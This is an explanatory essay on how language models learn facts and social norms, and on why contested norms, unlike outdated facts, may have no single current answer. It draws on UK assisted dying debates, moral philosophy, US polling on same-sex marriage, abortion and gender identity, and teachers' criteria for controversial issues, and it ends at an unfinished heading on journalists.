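# Contested norms and language models: what a model should learn when a society has no single current answer

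## How does a contested norm differ from a fact that has gone out of date?

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write from statistical patterns in a very large body of text. Developers stop collecting that text at some date, so every model falls behind as the world changes. Engineers have workable remedies for outdated facts. Norms, the rules about how people ought to act, are harder because the religious groups, generations and parties of a single society may hold different ones at the same time. There may then be no current answer for a model to learn.

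### How a model learns, and when it stops

During pre-training, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the word the human author wrote becomes a little more probable. For a text of words w_1 to w_T, the procedure reduces the average of −log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}). This formula has no term for whether a statement is true or whether a moral judgement is right, so the procedure treats a sentence naming a prime minister and a sentence condemning assisted suicide alike, as strings of words that somebody wrote. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that methods of this kind are poorly placed to tell correct information from incorrect.

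Preference tuning comes afterwards. Human raters, or another AI model, judge candidate answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers that the raters prefer. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) describes the common version, in which human feedback trains a "reward model" that then guides further training. Raters bring their own norms, and where they disagree, the tuning has to handle the disagreement somehow, even if only by averaging their judgements.

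A model's training cutoff is the date of its latest training text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how a cutoff affects performance. They trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of text. The first model's text ended in September 2017, while the second's included text from 2018 and 2019, the years the test articles came from. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. On the largest news collection, the model with the earlier cutoff scored 21.33, 16 per cent worse than the other model's 18.38, and the gap widened as the test articles got further from that cutoff. Performance declined faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. A smaller model trained on recent text could outperform even a model 60 per cent larger trained without it.

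Reading an article did help the stale model. Its perplexity on a newly current word was about 695 the first time the word appeared. At the second occurrence it fell to about 76, provided the first was still within the text the model could take in, because the model could copy the word. Today's assistants rely on the same ability when they fetch a web page before answering.

### Two questions side by side

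A model with a cutoff in June 2026 will name Keir Starmer as prime minister of the United Kingdom. That was true when journalists wrote the text it learned from, but it became false on 20 July 2026, when Andy Burnham took office at a meeting with the King, according to the Associated Press in *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister* (2026). The government published *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* (2026) the same day. In late October, Petrov's *UK Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still listed Burnham in the post. The answer changes often, and Burnham is the seventh prime minister in a decade, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026). Yet people can easily say what would show an answer to be wrong. A formal appointment makes someone prime minister, public records log it,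 and people agree on who holds the post whether they loathe Burnham or admire him.

The question "May a doctor help a terminally ill adult to die?" has two readings, because "may" can have two meanings. If it means "does the law of England and Wales allow it", the question works just like the one about the prime minister. A 1961 statute, as later amended, makes assisting a suicide a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. On 11 September 2026 the House of Commons rejected a bill to allow assisted deaths for adults with less than six months to live, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. The vote was 286 to 270, as the Associated Press reported in *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026). Anyone can look up the current law, and the next Act of Parliament could change it.

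If "may" means "is it right", looking things up can answer only part of the question. Some of the dispute is about facts. Zubir Ahmed, a member of Parliament and cancer surgeon, told the Commons that he was wrong as often as right when asked whether a patient had six months left. Other opponents feared that vulnerable people would come under pressure. Researchers could compare doctors' forecasts with dates of death and look for coercion in Australia, Belgium or Spain, where assisted dying is legal. Even if the results reassured everybody, figures on coercion would have no bearing on the objection of Archbishop Richard Moth, the leader of Catholics in England and Wales, who called the bill "wrong in principle". Lauren Edwards, the bill's sponsor, called the existing law "too cruel and too unjust", and it is hard to see what survey or trial would refute that. A month after the vote, the health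 law professor Mullock (2026), in *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, judged the debate far from over.

### What people disagree about when they disagree about a norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow if they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule, and the normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it. For example, most people will wait their turn in a queue while others do, but many stop waiting once everybody pushes in. Social norms differ from laws, which are backed by formal sanctions, and from moral rules, which a person may follow regardless of what others do.

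Behaviour alone does not show what a society's norms are. Bicchieri imagines a country where bribery is widespread even though it is illegal and many people personally condemn it. Private opinion is also an unreliable guide to norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a personal normative belief, what someone thinks people should do, from a normative expectation, what that person believes others think people should do. It describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A model trained on text by those landlords could learn a norm that none of them held.

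A contested norm is a rule about how people ought to act that sizeable groups within one society currently disagree about. A settled norm is one that nearly everyone in the society accepts, or that people treat as closed to debate. Both terms are broader than Bicchieri's, since they include what she calls moral rules. A Catholic doctor who would refuse to assist a death regardless of what others do or expect is following a moral rule in her sense, but the norm is still contested because many people in the doctor's society reject it.

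A claim about who holds a norm is factual, and it is true or false whatever one thinks of the norm itself. At the end of August 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,133 British adults aged 16 to 75 and found that 68 per cent wanted it to be legal for a doctor to prescribe life-ending medication to a terminally ill patient if certain conditions were met (*2 in 3 Britons support legalisation of assisted dying in principle*, 2026). In a survey for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 26 per cent of Muslims agreed with legalisation, compared with 80 per cent of people with no religion. Another pollster can check such figures by putting the same question to a new sample.

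Measured support for assisted dying depends a good deal on the wording of the question. Support stood at 79 per cent on a shorter question in the 2025 British Social Attitudes survey, which the campaign group Dignity in Dying cites in *Support remains overwhelming for assisted dying as public rejects lords delay*. Among Ipsos's respondents, it dropped to 31 per cent for patients who are not terminally ill but suffer unbearable mental or emotional distress. So "most Britons support assisted dying" is an imprecise claim that someone can make more specific and then test.

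Poll figures go out of date just as the prime minister's name does, and a model can update them the same way, by reading a newer poll. But the 68 per cent figure can't settle whether the doctor may do it without the added premise that the majority's view ought to prevail. That premise is itself a norm, and Archbishop Moth would presumably not accept it.

### Three things "no single answer" can mean

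When people say that a question like this has "no single answer", they can mean three different things. They may mean only that people disagree, in which case a model could in principle still give the correct answer. They may mean that there is no truth in the matter, in which case there is no correct answer for a model to give. Or they may mean that no person, body or procedure has the authority to settle the question in a way all sides would accept, in which case somebody at the company that builds the model ends up deciding without that authority.

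Whether a question has a true answer is separate from whether an authority can settle it and whether the public agrees. In 1955 about 83 per cent of Swedish voters rejected a proposal to start driving on the right. The government made the change anyway, in September 1967, and drivers complied. Neither side of the road was the true one beforehand, and the public had opposed the change, but Sweden had an authority that could settle the matter. The question of who murdered Andrew and Abby Borden in Massachusetts in 1892 does have a true answer, because someone killed them. A jury acquitted Lizzie, Andrew's daughter and Abby's stepdaughter, in 1893, which closed the case against her in law, but people have argued about her guilt ever since.

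People in Britain plainly disagree about assisted dying. Nearly everyone accepts Parliament's authority over what doctors may lawfully do, including campaigners who think it got the answer wrong, but hardly anyone accepts its authority over what is right. Ministers did not ask for that authority. On its page for the *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* (2026), the government said it was neutral on the principle of assisted dying, and Burnham abstained so as not to "unduly influence the debate". That leaves the question of whether one answer is true, which philosophers have worked on for a long time.

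### Does disagreement show that there is no truth?

Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, finds an early form of the argument from disagreement in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that people disagree about whether the same thing is good or bad and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. This conclusion does not follow from disagreement alone. People once disagreed about whether the earth moves, even though that question had a correct answer.

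J. L. Mackie's version of the argument from moral disagreement, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), is better because it depends on what explains the disagreement. Moral codes differ between societies, and between groups and classes within one society. Scientists disagree too, but usually because they have too little evidence about something they are all studying. Mackie thought this explanation was implausible for moral disagreement. He argued that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. If ways of life explain moral views, we don't need objective moral facts to explain them, and the case for believing in such facts weakens. According to the encyclopedia entry *Realism Moral* (2014), sceptics of this kind attribute moral beliefs to popular opinion, social pressure, conventional practice or emotional response, any of which, they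 say, would produce the same beliefs in a world without moral facts.

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, have several replies to the argument from disagreement. Self-interest, factual error and bad reasoning distort moral views just as they distort views about economics, so a realist can explain much of the variety without denying that some moral claims are true. The argument may also undermine itself, because philosophers dispute Mackie's premises as stubbornly as the public disputes euthanasia. If dispute discredits a claim, it discredits those premises too. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch concludes that arguments resting on disagreement itself have "almost no weight", and that the serious objections to realism rest on something else.

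The fact that people differ does not seem enough to show that "nothing is true". Mackie's demand for an explanation of the disagreement is harder to dismiss, but it depends on an account of where moral beliefs come from, and that account would be just as troubling if everyone agreed.

Whether a model's norm can be corrected also depends on what a moral disagreement is. Realists treat it as a conflict of beliefs, at most one of which is true, so a correction can replace a false belief with a true one. Tersman's *Moral Disagreement* explains that some rival theories treat it as a clash of attitudes, such as desires that cannot both be satisfied. If those theories are right, "correcting" a norm is an odd phrase, because the change doesn't replace anything false. But even a realist developer who is sure that a right answer about assisted dying exists has no test whose result Moth and Edwards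 would both accept.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls set aside the question of truth and attributed lasting disagreement to what he called the burdens of judgment. The evidence on hard questions is complex and conflicting, and moral concepts are vague at the edges. People who agree on which considerations matter still weigh them differently, partly because of their whole experience of life. In the Commons debate of September 2026, many members on both sides told stories of their own. These burdens affect careful and honest people too, so free discussion will not remove the disagreement, a condition Rawls called reasonable pluralism. He thought that only the oppressive use of state power could hold a whole society to one religious or moral doctrine.

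Someone who accepts reasonable pluralism can still think one side is right and argue for it. In 1997 Rawls joined five other philosophers in a brief that urged the US Supreme Court to recognise a right of terminally ill patients to a doctor's help in dying, which the Court unanimously declined to do. He could take a side while regarding the disagreement as permanent and many of his opponents as reasonable. His theory has a well-known weakness, however. Rawls was thinking chiefly of disagreements between religions and between whole moral philosophies, and he hoped for more agreement on basic justice. Jeremy Waldron objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that citizens disagree about justice just as deeply.

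### Partisan facts and official norms

People dispute facts as well as norms. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans give different answers to plain factual questions. Democrats, for example, are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan, although it fell. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, John Bullock and colleagues (2015) tested whether respondents believed their own answers. They offered some respondents, chosen at random, a small reward for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. In a second experiment, they also paid some respondents a smaller amount for admitting that they did not know, and the gap in that group shrank by about 80 per cent. Much of the apparent dispute seems to have come from party loyalty, and some of the rest from guessing. The remaining gap may be sincere error.

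Payment can do this only because experimenters and respondents agree on what makes an answer correct, in this case an official statistic. They have no such standard for whether assisted dying is acceptable, so a respondent offered a dollar for the correct answer could only guess the experimenter's opinion. Researchers can't pay for correct answers about the norm itself, but they can pay for accuracy about what other people think. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) had participants rate how socially appropriate various actions were, and rewarded them for matching the most common rating in the group.

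Law also blurs the line between a contested norm and an outdated fact, because it gives some norms an official, dated answer. On 20 June 2025 the Commons passed an almost identical bill by 314 votes to 291, according to the voting record in Beyond the Vote's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2025). It never became law, because members of the unelected House of Lords in effect kept debating it until time ran out. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2025 might well tell a patient that legalisation was coming. Correcting that is an ordinary factual update, like replacing Starmer with Burnham. The norm is still contested after the update, since Ipsos recorded its 68 per cent less than a fortnight before the Commons refused.

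### The warnings of 2021

As early as 2021, researchers raised the concern in three papers that language models might lag behind society's norms as well as its facts. Their wording in each paper shows how far they assumed that society was moving in a particular direction.

Lazaridou and colleagues, writing about a "constantly evolving" world, noticed that their outdated model struggled with terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", which they tied to cultural changes on which "public perception and discourse have evolved". They don't say in that phrase where perception is heading, though they write as if there were a single public whose perception changes. They measured how well the model predicted words, and a critic of MeToo uses the word as readily as a supporter. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model falls behind what people talk about, but it is not evidence about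 whether the model falls behind what people ought to think.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that social movements produce new norms and new language. They warned that technology relying on a model trained on older text risks "value-lock", in which it entrenches "older, less-inclusive understandings". That wording makes the direction of change explicit, since a model that catches up becomes more inclusive.

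Weidinger and colleagues objected to models that perpetuate norms which exclude people, such as the assumption that a family always consists of a father, a mother and a child. Their objection would apply even if the norm were only a week old. Someone with a traditional view of the family would deny that the model needed updating.

All of these researchers may be right that wider categories are better, but that is a moral claim, and the age of a norm is not a moral reason. Some American survey trends, such as the long rise in approval of interracial marriage, fit the picture of a society moving in one direction. Assisted dying in Britain fits it rather badly. The Commons voted for it in 2025 and against it in 2026. Support for bringing the bill back was higher among people aged 55 to 75, at 67 per cent, than among those aged 16 to 34, at 52 per cent, so a developer who looked to the young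 to predict where opinion was heading would have found less support among them. After the defeat, the Associated Press reported, Edwards predicted that Britain would legalise the practice in the end because the rest of the world was already moving that way. The forecast may prove correct, but a developer who updated a model because of it in September 2026 would have been relying on one side's view of history.

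Some newer work has loosened the assumption. Maghool and Ceravolo prefer to define bias as deviation from a chosen reference rather than simply from an objective truth. The reference might be a distribution of data, the accepted practice of a profession or a set of normative expectations, and they add that what looks biased in one setting "may reflect intentional alignment in another". By that reasoning, a norm is outdated only relative to a particular group of people and date, which someone has to choose. Their paper still counts historical injustice and stereotypes among the distortions that models reproduce, so it keeps the idea of a right direction for cases where most readers will agree on one. It is a single paper about bias in general, so it is weak evidence of where the whole field stood in 2026. If a patient asks a model about assisted dying, a developer using this definition would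 have to choose between British adults, British doctors, Parliament and the Catholic Church as the reference, and the same answer could count as biased by one of these and sound by another.

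## Do partisan, generational and religious groups move apart on norms, or does one follow another?

Groups change their views over time, but not always together. One group may follow another after a delay. Two groups may move in parallel and stay the same distance apart, or they may move away from each other. A group can also give up a view it had been adopting. American surveys on same-sex marriage, abortion and gender identity show all four patterns, and "the current answer" means something different in each pattern.

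Most of the figures come from three pollsters. Gallup telephoned 1,001 adults in May 2026 for *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), with a margin of error of four points for the whole sample. PRRI, an institute that studies religion and politics, surveyed about 22,000 adults during 2025 for *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026) and *Mapping Abortion Views Across the 50 States* (2026). Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults in January 2026, nearly all of them online, and reported the results in *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) and *Public Opinion on Abortion* (Mitchell, 2026).

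Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while Gallup and PRRI report independents separately. Question wording differs too, so comparing years within a row of the table is safer than comparing levels between rows. All figures are percentages of respondents who agree.

| Statement | Years | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law should recognise same-sex marriages (Gallup) | 2022 → 2026 | 55 → 37 | 73 → 67 | 87 → 87 | 71 → 65 |
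| Same-sex couples should be able to marry legally (PRRI) | 2015 → 2025 | 34 → 49 | 58 → 69 | 66 → 83 | 53 → 65 |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases (Hartig and colleagues; Mitchell) | 2007 → 2026 | 39 → 36 | in the parties | 63 → 84 | 52 → 60 |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases (PRRI) | 2010 → 2025 | 35 → 38 | 54 → 65 | 71 → 86 | 55 → 61 |
| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable (Gallup) | 2021 → 2026 | 22 → 5 | 48 → 42 | 67 → 60 | 46 → 38 |
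| Transgender people should have to use bathrooms for their sex at birth (PRRI) | 2016 → Sept. 2025 | 44 → 81 | 37 → 51 | 27 → 30 | 35 → 54 |

### Same-sex marriage up to 2022

Gallup asks whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid, "with the same rights as traditional marriages". Support rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 42 per cent in 2006, and peaked at 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023 (Gallup 2026). Democrats reached majority support first. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) shows that more than half of Democrats have been in favour since 2004 and more than half of independents since 2011. Republicans reached a majority in 2021, seventeen years after Democrats.

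A separate series, in Pew Research Center's *Public opinion on same-sex marriage*, shows a similar delay. In 2004, 43 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners favoured same-sex marriage, and Republicans and Republican leaners reached 44 per cent in 2019. Only 38 per cent of Republicans were in favour in 2015, so an observer who called the Democrats' answer current and the Republicans' answer a relic that year would have been forecasting Republican opinion and describing it poorly.

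Religious groups moved in parallel. Between 2004 and 2019, support rose from 11 to 29 per cent among white evangelical Protestants and from 61 to 79 per cent among people with no religion. Both groups gained 18 points, so the gap between them stayed at 50 points. By 2019, the 2004 figure for either group was badly out of date. But most evangelicals were still opposed and most unaffiliated people were still in favour, so the two groups together had no single current answer.

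Age groups have moved closer together, at least in PRRI's data. Support among people aged 65 and over rose from 41 per cent in 2015 to 61 per cent in 2025, while support among those under 30 fell from 71 to 67 per cent. Gallup still finds a wide gap between adults under 35, of whom 78 per cent are in favour, and those aged 55 and over, of whom 52 per cent are.

### Have both parties moved the same way?

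In *Was there a culture war?* (2020), Baldassarri and Park argued that scholars had mistaken one party changing later than the other for polarisation. They compared the share of liberal answers among Democrats, Republicans and the public as a whole, using every issue question that the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, had asked at least three times between 1972 and 2016. They added moral questions because the study had few.

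On economic and civil rights questions, they found that opinion had become more divided by party. About 32 per cent of the public thought in both 1972 and 2016 that the government should make sure everyone had a job and a good standard of living. Between 1972 and 2012, however, support rose from 39 to 47 per cent among Democrats and fell from 20 to 13 per cent among Republicans. On moral questions (gay rights, gender roles, sexual behaviour and marijuana), both parties had become more liberal, and Democrats had started earlier.

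They attribute this to new views spreading through the media and conversation. Few people adopt a new view at first, then many do as they meet others who hold it, and finally the rise slows because few persuadable people are left. Plotted over time, the share of people who hold the view forms an S-shaped curve. Democrats mostly talk politics with other Democrats, so if the first adopters are Democrats, their party's curve rises first. The gap between the parties grows while Democrats are changing quickly and shrinks when Republicans later do the same. An analyst with only the early years of data can easily mistake the growing gap for a permanent split.

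Their data stop in 2016, and opinion on same-sex marriage has not followed the curve since. Gallup put the gap between the parties at 32 points in 2022, 47 in 2025 and 50 in 2026, although it should have been closing by then. Baldassarri and Park allowed that a gap might never close completely, because some people may not be open to the new view at all. But their account of moral issues gives no reason to expect a party to adopt a view and then go back on it.

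### The Republican reversal

Gallup found 55 per cent of Republicans in favour of same-sex marriage in 2021 and 2022, 41 per cent in 2025 and 37 per cent in 2026. The share of Republicans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable has dropped 21 points since 2022, to 35 per cent. PRRI, however, found 49 per cent of Republicans in favour of same-sex marriage in 2025, up from 34 per cent ten years earlier, and reports no similar drop.

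Sampling error could explain part of the difference. A Gallup poll of 1,001 adults includes perhaps 300 Republicans, so one year's figure could easily be off by six or seven points, whereas PRRI's sample includes several thousand Republicans. But chance is unlikely to explain a decline that Gallup has now recorded four years running. The wording may also matter. PRRI asks about "allowing same-sex couples to marry legally", and a Republican who would leave the present law alone might still object to Gallup's comparison with traditional marriages. That could make Gallup's figures lower than PRRI's, but it can't explain why they fell, because Gallup didn't change its question.

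Answers to PRRI's other questions do suggest a retreat. Republican support for laws against discrimination in jobs, housing and public accommodations on grounds of sexuality or gender identity fell from 66 per cent in 2022 to 56 per cent in 2025. Among Republicans under 30, it fell from 74 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent. Republicans have very probably become less supportive of gay and transgender rights, though it is still unclear how far this extends to same-sex marriage.

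The cause is harder to establish. Jeffrey Jones, a senior editor at Gallup, suggested in Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) that the 2024 election campaign may have played a part. The campaign can't be the whole explanation, since Gallup's figures for Republicans were already falling in May 2023. Some supporters of same-sex marriage may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans, which would lower the Republican figure without anyone changing their mind. But changes in party identification can't explain the fall in national support, which since 2022 has dropped by six points in Gallup's polls and four in PRRI's.

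A trend in a group's views can reverse. In the spring of 2022, most Republicans supported same-sex marriage, and their support had been growing for years. Someone who concluded then that Republican opposition had ended for good would have been wrong, because by 2026 most Republicans opposed it, according to Gallup.

### Abortion

Pew and PRRI both ask whether abortion should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most or illegal in all. PRRI's wording, printed in its *2025 American Values Atlas Reproductive Rights Module Wave 1-4* (2026), is "Do you think the following should be legal or illegal?" In Pew's survey of January 2026, 60 per cent chose one of the two "legal" answers. ABC News and The Washington Post also found 60 per cent in 1995, but the figure fell to 47 per cent in 2009.

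Although that total was stable, the gap between the parties doubled from 24 points in 2007 to 48 points in 2026. Almost all of the change was among Democrats. Republicans have hardly moved in nearly twenty years, so they are not following Democrats after a delay. Some Republicans have softened their opposition without coming to support legal abortion. PRRI found that the share who want abortion to be illegal in every case fell from 22 per cent in 2010 to 13 per cent in 2025.

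Americans are moving apart on abortion by party and slightly apart by churchgoing, but closer together by age. PRRI found that support for legal abortion among people aged 65 and over rose from 47 to 60 per cent between 2010 and 2025, which brought them level with the country as a whole. In Pew's survey, only nine points separate adults under 30 (66 per cent) from those aged 65 and over (57 per cent). Religion still divides people sharply, with support at 24 per cent among white evangelical Protestants and 82 per cent among the unaffiliated. Since 2010, support has stayed steady among people who attend services, and is now 32 per cent among those who go every week. Among those who seldom or never go, it has risen from 72 to 76 per cent.

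People who switch parties may account for some of the partisan gap. In *Once More unto the Breach*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina cites research in which abortion was the only modern issue that led people to change their party to fit their view. A working paper by Klaus Desmet, Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and Romain Wacziarg, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review's *Cultural Polarization Isn't New*, also supports the idea that sorting matters. They used 76 questions that the General Social Survey, a national academic survey, asked between 1972 and 2016. In their account, Americans have been about equally divided over moral and religious values for forty years, but the alignment of those divisions with party is new.

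For abortion, the national figure is a poor guide to a "current answer". It was 60 per cent in both 1995 and 2026, but the 2026 figure was roughly midway between one party at 36 per cent and the other at 84. A reader learns much more from a recent figure for Democrats or for Republicans.

### Gender identity

Polling on transgender issues covers fewer years. Gallup first asked in 2021 whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable, regardless of what the respondent thinks the law should be. PRRI first asked about bathroom laws in 2016. Republicans, independents and Democrats have all become more conservative on both questions, though Democrats have moved little on bathrooms. Republican support for bathroom laws nearly doubled in nine years.

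In Gallup's latest poll, 57 per cent of adults under 35 considered changing one's gender acceptable, compared with 24 per cent of those aged 55 and over. PRRI found that 78 per cent of white evangelical Protestants and 38 per cent of people with no religion favour bathroom laws.

The data don't yet show whether Democrats are following Republicans toward a stricter norm or the parties are separating for good. The first possibility would be Baldassarri and Park's theory in reverse, with Republicans adopting the stricter norm early and Democrats late. Democrats' views on the moral question were fairly steady until 2026, and Gallup put that question to only about 750 people, so the drop that year may be noise.

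Opinion also varies from one norm to another. PRRI found that 71 per cent of Americans, including 57 per cent of Republicans, agree that transgender people deserve the same rights and protections as everyone else. Of those who agree, 49 per cent also favour the bathroom laws, a combination that activists on either side would probably call inconsistent.

Opinion in Britain has turned in the same direction without American parties to drive it. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share who thought transgender people should be able to change the sex on their birth certificate fell from 53 per cent in 2019 to 30 per cent in 2022. An earlier reversal in the same survey did not last. The share who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" fell from 17 per cent in 1983 to 11 per cent in 1987, during the AIDS epidemic, but had reached 67 per cent by 2022. A reader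 of the 1987 survey could not have known whether the fall was a new trend or an interruption, and readers of Gallup's 2026 figures are in much the same position.

### Do people change their minds, or do younger people replace them?

Public opinion can change because individuals change their minds or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. The second process is called cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested which process better fits American data. They used 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014, when the survey interviewed the same people three times, two years apart.

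They wrote down two simple models of how a person i answers at time t:

- Active updating: y_it = y_i,t−1 + v_it. The person starts from the previous answer and adds whatever has happened since (v), so a change carries over into later answers.
- Settled dispositions: y_it = U_i + v_it. The person has a fixed tendency (U), and events only push the answer away from it temporarily.

Three interviews with the same person are enough to distinguish the models. Suppose a man says in 2006 that a working mother can't have as warm a relationship with her children as a stay-at-home mother, and in 2008 says that she can. If he has updated his view, his 2008 answer best predicts his 2010 answer, and the 2006 answer adds nothing. If his disposition is settled, the two earlier answers predict the 2010 answer equally well, because each reflects the same underlying tendency plus some noise.

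Across the 183 questions, the results fitted settled dispositions better. Most of the change between interviews was short-lived or measurement error, and Kiley and Vaisey found little evidence that many adults had changed their views for good. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, in public behaviour such as churchgoing, and on high-profile issues. People were also more likely to change their party for good than their general political outlook, which makes it more plausible that party switching widens the gaps between parties.

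Same-sex marriage looks like one of the exceptions. In Pew's figures for 2004, support was 18 per cent in the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945), 30 per cent among Baby Boomers, 40 per cent in Generation X and 44 per cent among Millennials. If nobody had changed their mind after that, even a country made up only of Millennials would have reached just 44 per cent. By 2019, national support was 61 per cent, and support had risen by at least 18 points in every generation, including 27 points in the Silent Generation. Generational replacement contributed to the rise, but many people must also have changed their minds.

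Replacement is a better explanation for the shift among older Americans on abortion. Most people aged 50 to 64 already supported legal abortion in 2010, and many of them have since turned 65. Replacement can't explain why Republican support for same-sex marriage fell 18 points in four years in Gallup's polling, because too few voters die or come of age in that time. Kiley and Vaisey's settled model allows a whole population to shift temporarily and then drift back, so the Republican fall might reverse. Eight years of data also cover only a short part of a life. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that longer-running surveys have found people's attitudes changing after major life events. He used six of these surveys, including Australia's, to develop a model in which early experience has a lasting effect but later change remains possible.

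### Differences within groups, and mistaken beliefs about them

A group's average is a poor guide to any one member's view. In Pew's survey, 26 per cent of conservatives among Republicans and Republican leaners think abortion should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 53 per cent of moderates and liberals. On the Democratic side, the figures are 93 per cent for liberals and 77 per cent for conservatives and moderates. Two Republicans picked at random from the survey would disagree on this question about 45 per cent of the time, and a random Republican and a random Democrat would disagree about 58 per cent of the time. The difference is perhaps smaller than talk of two opposed camps suggests.

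Many people also hold conflicting views themselves. A third of Americans told Pew that two statements each described their view at least somewhat well: that the decision to have an abortion should belong solely to the pregnant woman, and that an embryo is a person with rights. Pew Research Center (2026) sorted the public by political and cultural values instead of by party and identified nine groups. Most Americans belonged to groups in a large, politically mixed centre.

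People often misjudge what others think, as did the landlords who wrongly believed that their colleagues would turn away unmarried couples. *Misperceptions About Others* (Leonardo Bursztyn and David Yang, 2022) combined two decades of research and found such errors on many subjects. The errors tend to run in one direction instead of cancelling out. People misjudge other groups more than their own, and they tend to assume that others think as they do. In one of the best-known experiments, by Bursztyn and two other colleagues, most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but most of them underestimated how many other men did.

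Americans make similar mistakes about their political opponents. In 2019 the research group More in Common reported that Democrats and Republicans each thought about 55 per cent of the other side held extreme views, when the true share was nearer 30 per cent. Errors like these can keep a norm in place after most people have privately abandoned it, because people still expect disapproval from neighbours who would not disapprove. They also make people's impressions of current opinion a poor substitute for asking people their own views. Showing people the real figures usually corrects such beliefs and sometimes changes what people do, at least in the short run.

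## Who decides whether a norm is contested or settled?

A survey can measure how many people reject a norm, but somebody has to decide how many it takes to make the norm contested. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 65 per cent of Americans supported same-sex marriage and about a third did not. A developer could treat the question as contested and train the model to make the case for each main side without choosing, or treat it as settled and train the model to answer plainly. Teachers and journalists faced the same choice long before AI companies did, and they have argued over several rules for making it.

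### Rules for teachers

The British philosopher of education Michael Hand compared three of these rules in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). Teachers who teach a matter as settled try to get pupils to believe one answer, while those who teach it as controversial present the rival answers and let pupils make up their own minds.

Under the behavioural criterion, a matter is controversial if enough people disagree about it. Its main attraction is that a teacher can apply it without making any moral judgement. Robert Dearden, a philosopher of education, complained in 1981 that any group, however ignorant, could then make a matter controversial just by disputing it. For example, the shape of the earth would become controversial if enough people came to believe it was flat.

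Dearden's alternative, which Hand defends, is the epistemic criterion, under which a matter is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Hand thinks schools exist to turn pupils into people who believe and act on good reasons. He argues that when there are decisive reasons for one answer, a teacher who leaves the question open gives pupils a false picture of those reasons. Pushing one answer without decisive reasons makes pupils more certain than they should be.

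Hand's rule applies to views, not to the people who hold them. Rawls used the burdens of judgment to explain how careful and honest people come to disagree. But such a person can still hold a view that the available arguments defeat, so a disagreement between reasonable people may count as closed under Hand's rule.

Under the epistemic criterion, much depends on who judges which arguments have failed. In a 2007 article, Hand examined the main arguments that homosexuality is morally wrong, found that they fail, and concluded that schools should teach that homosexuality is morally legitimate. John Finnis and Robert George, legal philosophers who have spent decades defending one of those arguments, don't accept that it has failed.

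Under the political criterion, which applies only to moral questions, a question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal liberty and equal treatment by the law, do not settle it. A teacher could tell a class that racial discrimination is wrong, because equal citizenship rules it out, but would leave open whether sex before marriage is wrong. People of different religions can accept these public values for their own reasons, so the criterion looks fairer than one that relies on a philosopher's verdict. But citizens disagree about what equality and liberty require, an objection Waldron raised against Rawls. Rawls and the Supreme Court, for example, disagreed about what these values require on assisted dying.

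In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy drew on a study of about a thousand American high school students and their teachers. They call a question open when several competing answers are reasonable, and settled when people broadly agree that one answer is well warranted. For empirical questions, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, they think teachers should go by the evidence. For policy questions, they also consider whether the issue appears on ballots and in party platforms, or occupies courts, legislatures and political movements. Students will have to vote on such issues, so they need practice in discussing them.

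Hess had also noticed that issues "tip" between open and settled. Whether women should vote was once an open question in American politics and is now settled. Issues can also tip from settled to open, and while one is tipping, teachers disagree about which it is. This is a useful addition to Hand's scheme, because a rule that gives a verdict only at the start and end of a shift is least helpful during it, when people most want guidance.

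### Where journalists stop being neutral

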